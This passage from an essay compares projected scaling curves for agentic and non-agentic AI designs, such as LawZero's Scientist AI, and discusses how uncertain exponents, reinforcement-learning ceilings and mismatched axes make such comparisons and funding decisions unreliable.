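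The curves cross when C^0.04 = 1.25, at a C of about 265. The non-agentic design would take the lead at about $265 million, slightly more than LawZero's known funding of about $246 million. But if the second exponent is 0.12, the curves cross when C^0.02 = 1.25, at a C of about 70,000, or $70 billion.

| Investment, $ million | Agentic error | Non-agentic error, exponent 0.14 | Non-agentic error, exponent 0.12 |
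|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Lowering the non-agentic design's exponent by 0.03, to 0.11, halves the gap between the exponents, which squares the value of C at the crossing. The design would then need about $5,000 trillion to catch up, many times the annual output of the world economy, instead of an amount that donors could fund.

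A poorly funded design can't measure its exponent that well. Suppose LawZero could afford one run at $1 million and one at $10 million, and random variation typically changed each measured error by 2 per cent. The exponent would then have a standard error of about 0.012, so it would be hard to tell 0.12 from 0.14. With runs at $1 million and $10 billion, the standard error would be about 0.003. The better-funded design's curve would be more precise only because its budgets cover a wider range.

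The uncertainty also grows with the distance extrapolated. To predict the error at $10 billion from the two small runs, an analyst has to extend the line by three more tenfold steps, and the 2 per cent errors become a 10 per cent error in the prediction. That is large when the agent's predicted error at that budget is only about 16 per cent above the non-agent's, even with the favourable exponent. Somebody may already have spent $10 billion on the agent, in which case its error at that budget would not need to be predicted.

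More small runs would reduce this error only if the line stays straight. Early scaling curves misled researchers even for the best-studied design. The scaling study that encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3 recommended putting most additional computing into larger models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work found that the study's exponents were wrong, partly because its models were small and its parameter counts were incomplete. The better rule is to increase model size and data about equally. At 2023 budgets, a laboratory following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing for the same result.

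Poor tuning can change a curve's slope as well as its height. Teams disagreed about whether new optimizers keep their advantage in larger models because they chose settings at each size in different ways. A neglected design is likely to have well-chosen settings only at the sizes its inventors could afford to explore. Its large runs will then look worse than they should, and its curve will look too flat. Nordhaus's error instead makes the slower-growing design's curve look too steep, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

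### Training by reward, and its ceilings

Curves for reinforcement learning have a different shape, because success rates can't exceed 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on this problem, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. They fit an S-shaped curve:

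success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / C)^B)

At the midpoint, training has achieved half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the result at 100,000. This is good evidence for extrapolating a stable method to twice its budget, but comparing agents and non-agents at frontier scale might require extrapolating a hundredfold or more.

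Several training choices that looked worse early on did better later. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. Larger batches of training problems had a similar effect. The ranking of single calls and multi-step systems also reversed as token budgets grew, but here the budget is for training.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. Suppose two methods both start at zero with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a midpoint at 10,000 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 100 per cent and a midpoint at 20,000. After 500 hours, both succeed about 2.4 per cent of the time. After 200,000 hours, the first succeeds 48 per cent of the time and the second 91 per cent. This is another failure of identification, because data from far below the midpoint determine only a combination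 of ceiling and midpoint. Khatri and colleagues usually drop the first 1,500 hours from their fits because the curve is more stable without them, but a project with only 1,500 hours would then have no data left to fit.

A ceiling may also come from the engineering rather than the design. In one of their experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Repeated runs of their final method differed by only about 2 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Before this fix was found, an analyst would have taken 52 per cent for the method's limit. A design that few researchers have worked on probably has more such fixes left to find.

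These results come from non-agentic models, which were trained by reward and wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer without tools or an environment. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training and agentic interaction to future work, and Gundlach and colleagues exclude agent scaffolds from their estimates. The more recent *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to scale the compute used to sample answers from an LLM during reinforcement learning.

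### Curves that measure different things

Even good curves for both designs can be compared only if their axes measure the same things. Researchers usually plot a predictor's error on each token against its total training compute, but an agent's success rate against the compute used for reinforcement learning alone. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. Doubling the reinforcement learning would raise the model's total training compute by only 3.6 per cent. Any resulting improvement would therefore look much faster when plotted against total training compute than against reinforcement learning compute.

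The vertical axis can distort the comparison just as much. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. If it makes an error on 10 per cent of steps, it completes 35 per cent of tasks. Halving its error rate to 5 per cent raises this to 60 per cent. A predictor with the same reduction in error rate would gain only 5 points of accuracy. The agent's curve would be steeper because it is scored on whole tasks, even though both error rates halved.

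Lower prediction error doesn't always bring better results on tasks, either. Tay and colleagues tested ALBERT, a design that saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer. The large version had a lower prediction error than the small one (2.20 versus 2.36), but its score on a reading test called SQuAD was much worse (27.3 versus 77.1). A funder who saw only the prediction curve would have paid for the larger version. Tay and colleagues suspect that ALBERT's unusually heavy parameter sharing was partly responsible for the drop in score.

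The natural curve for a Scientist AI would plot the error in its probabilities, while the curve for a coding agent would plot the share of bugs it repairs. These curves have no meaningful crossing point because they measure different things. To put both systems on one graph, researchers would have to give them the same job, which again raises the question of who acts on the Scientist AI's answers.
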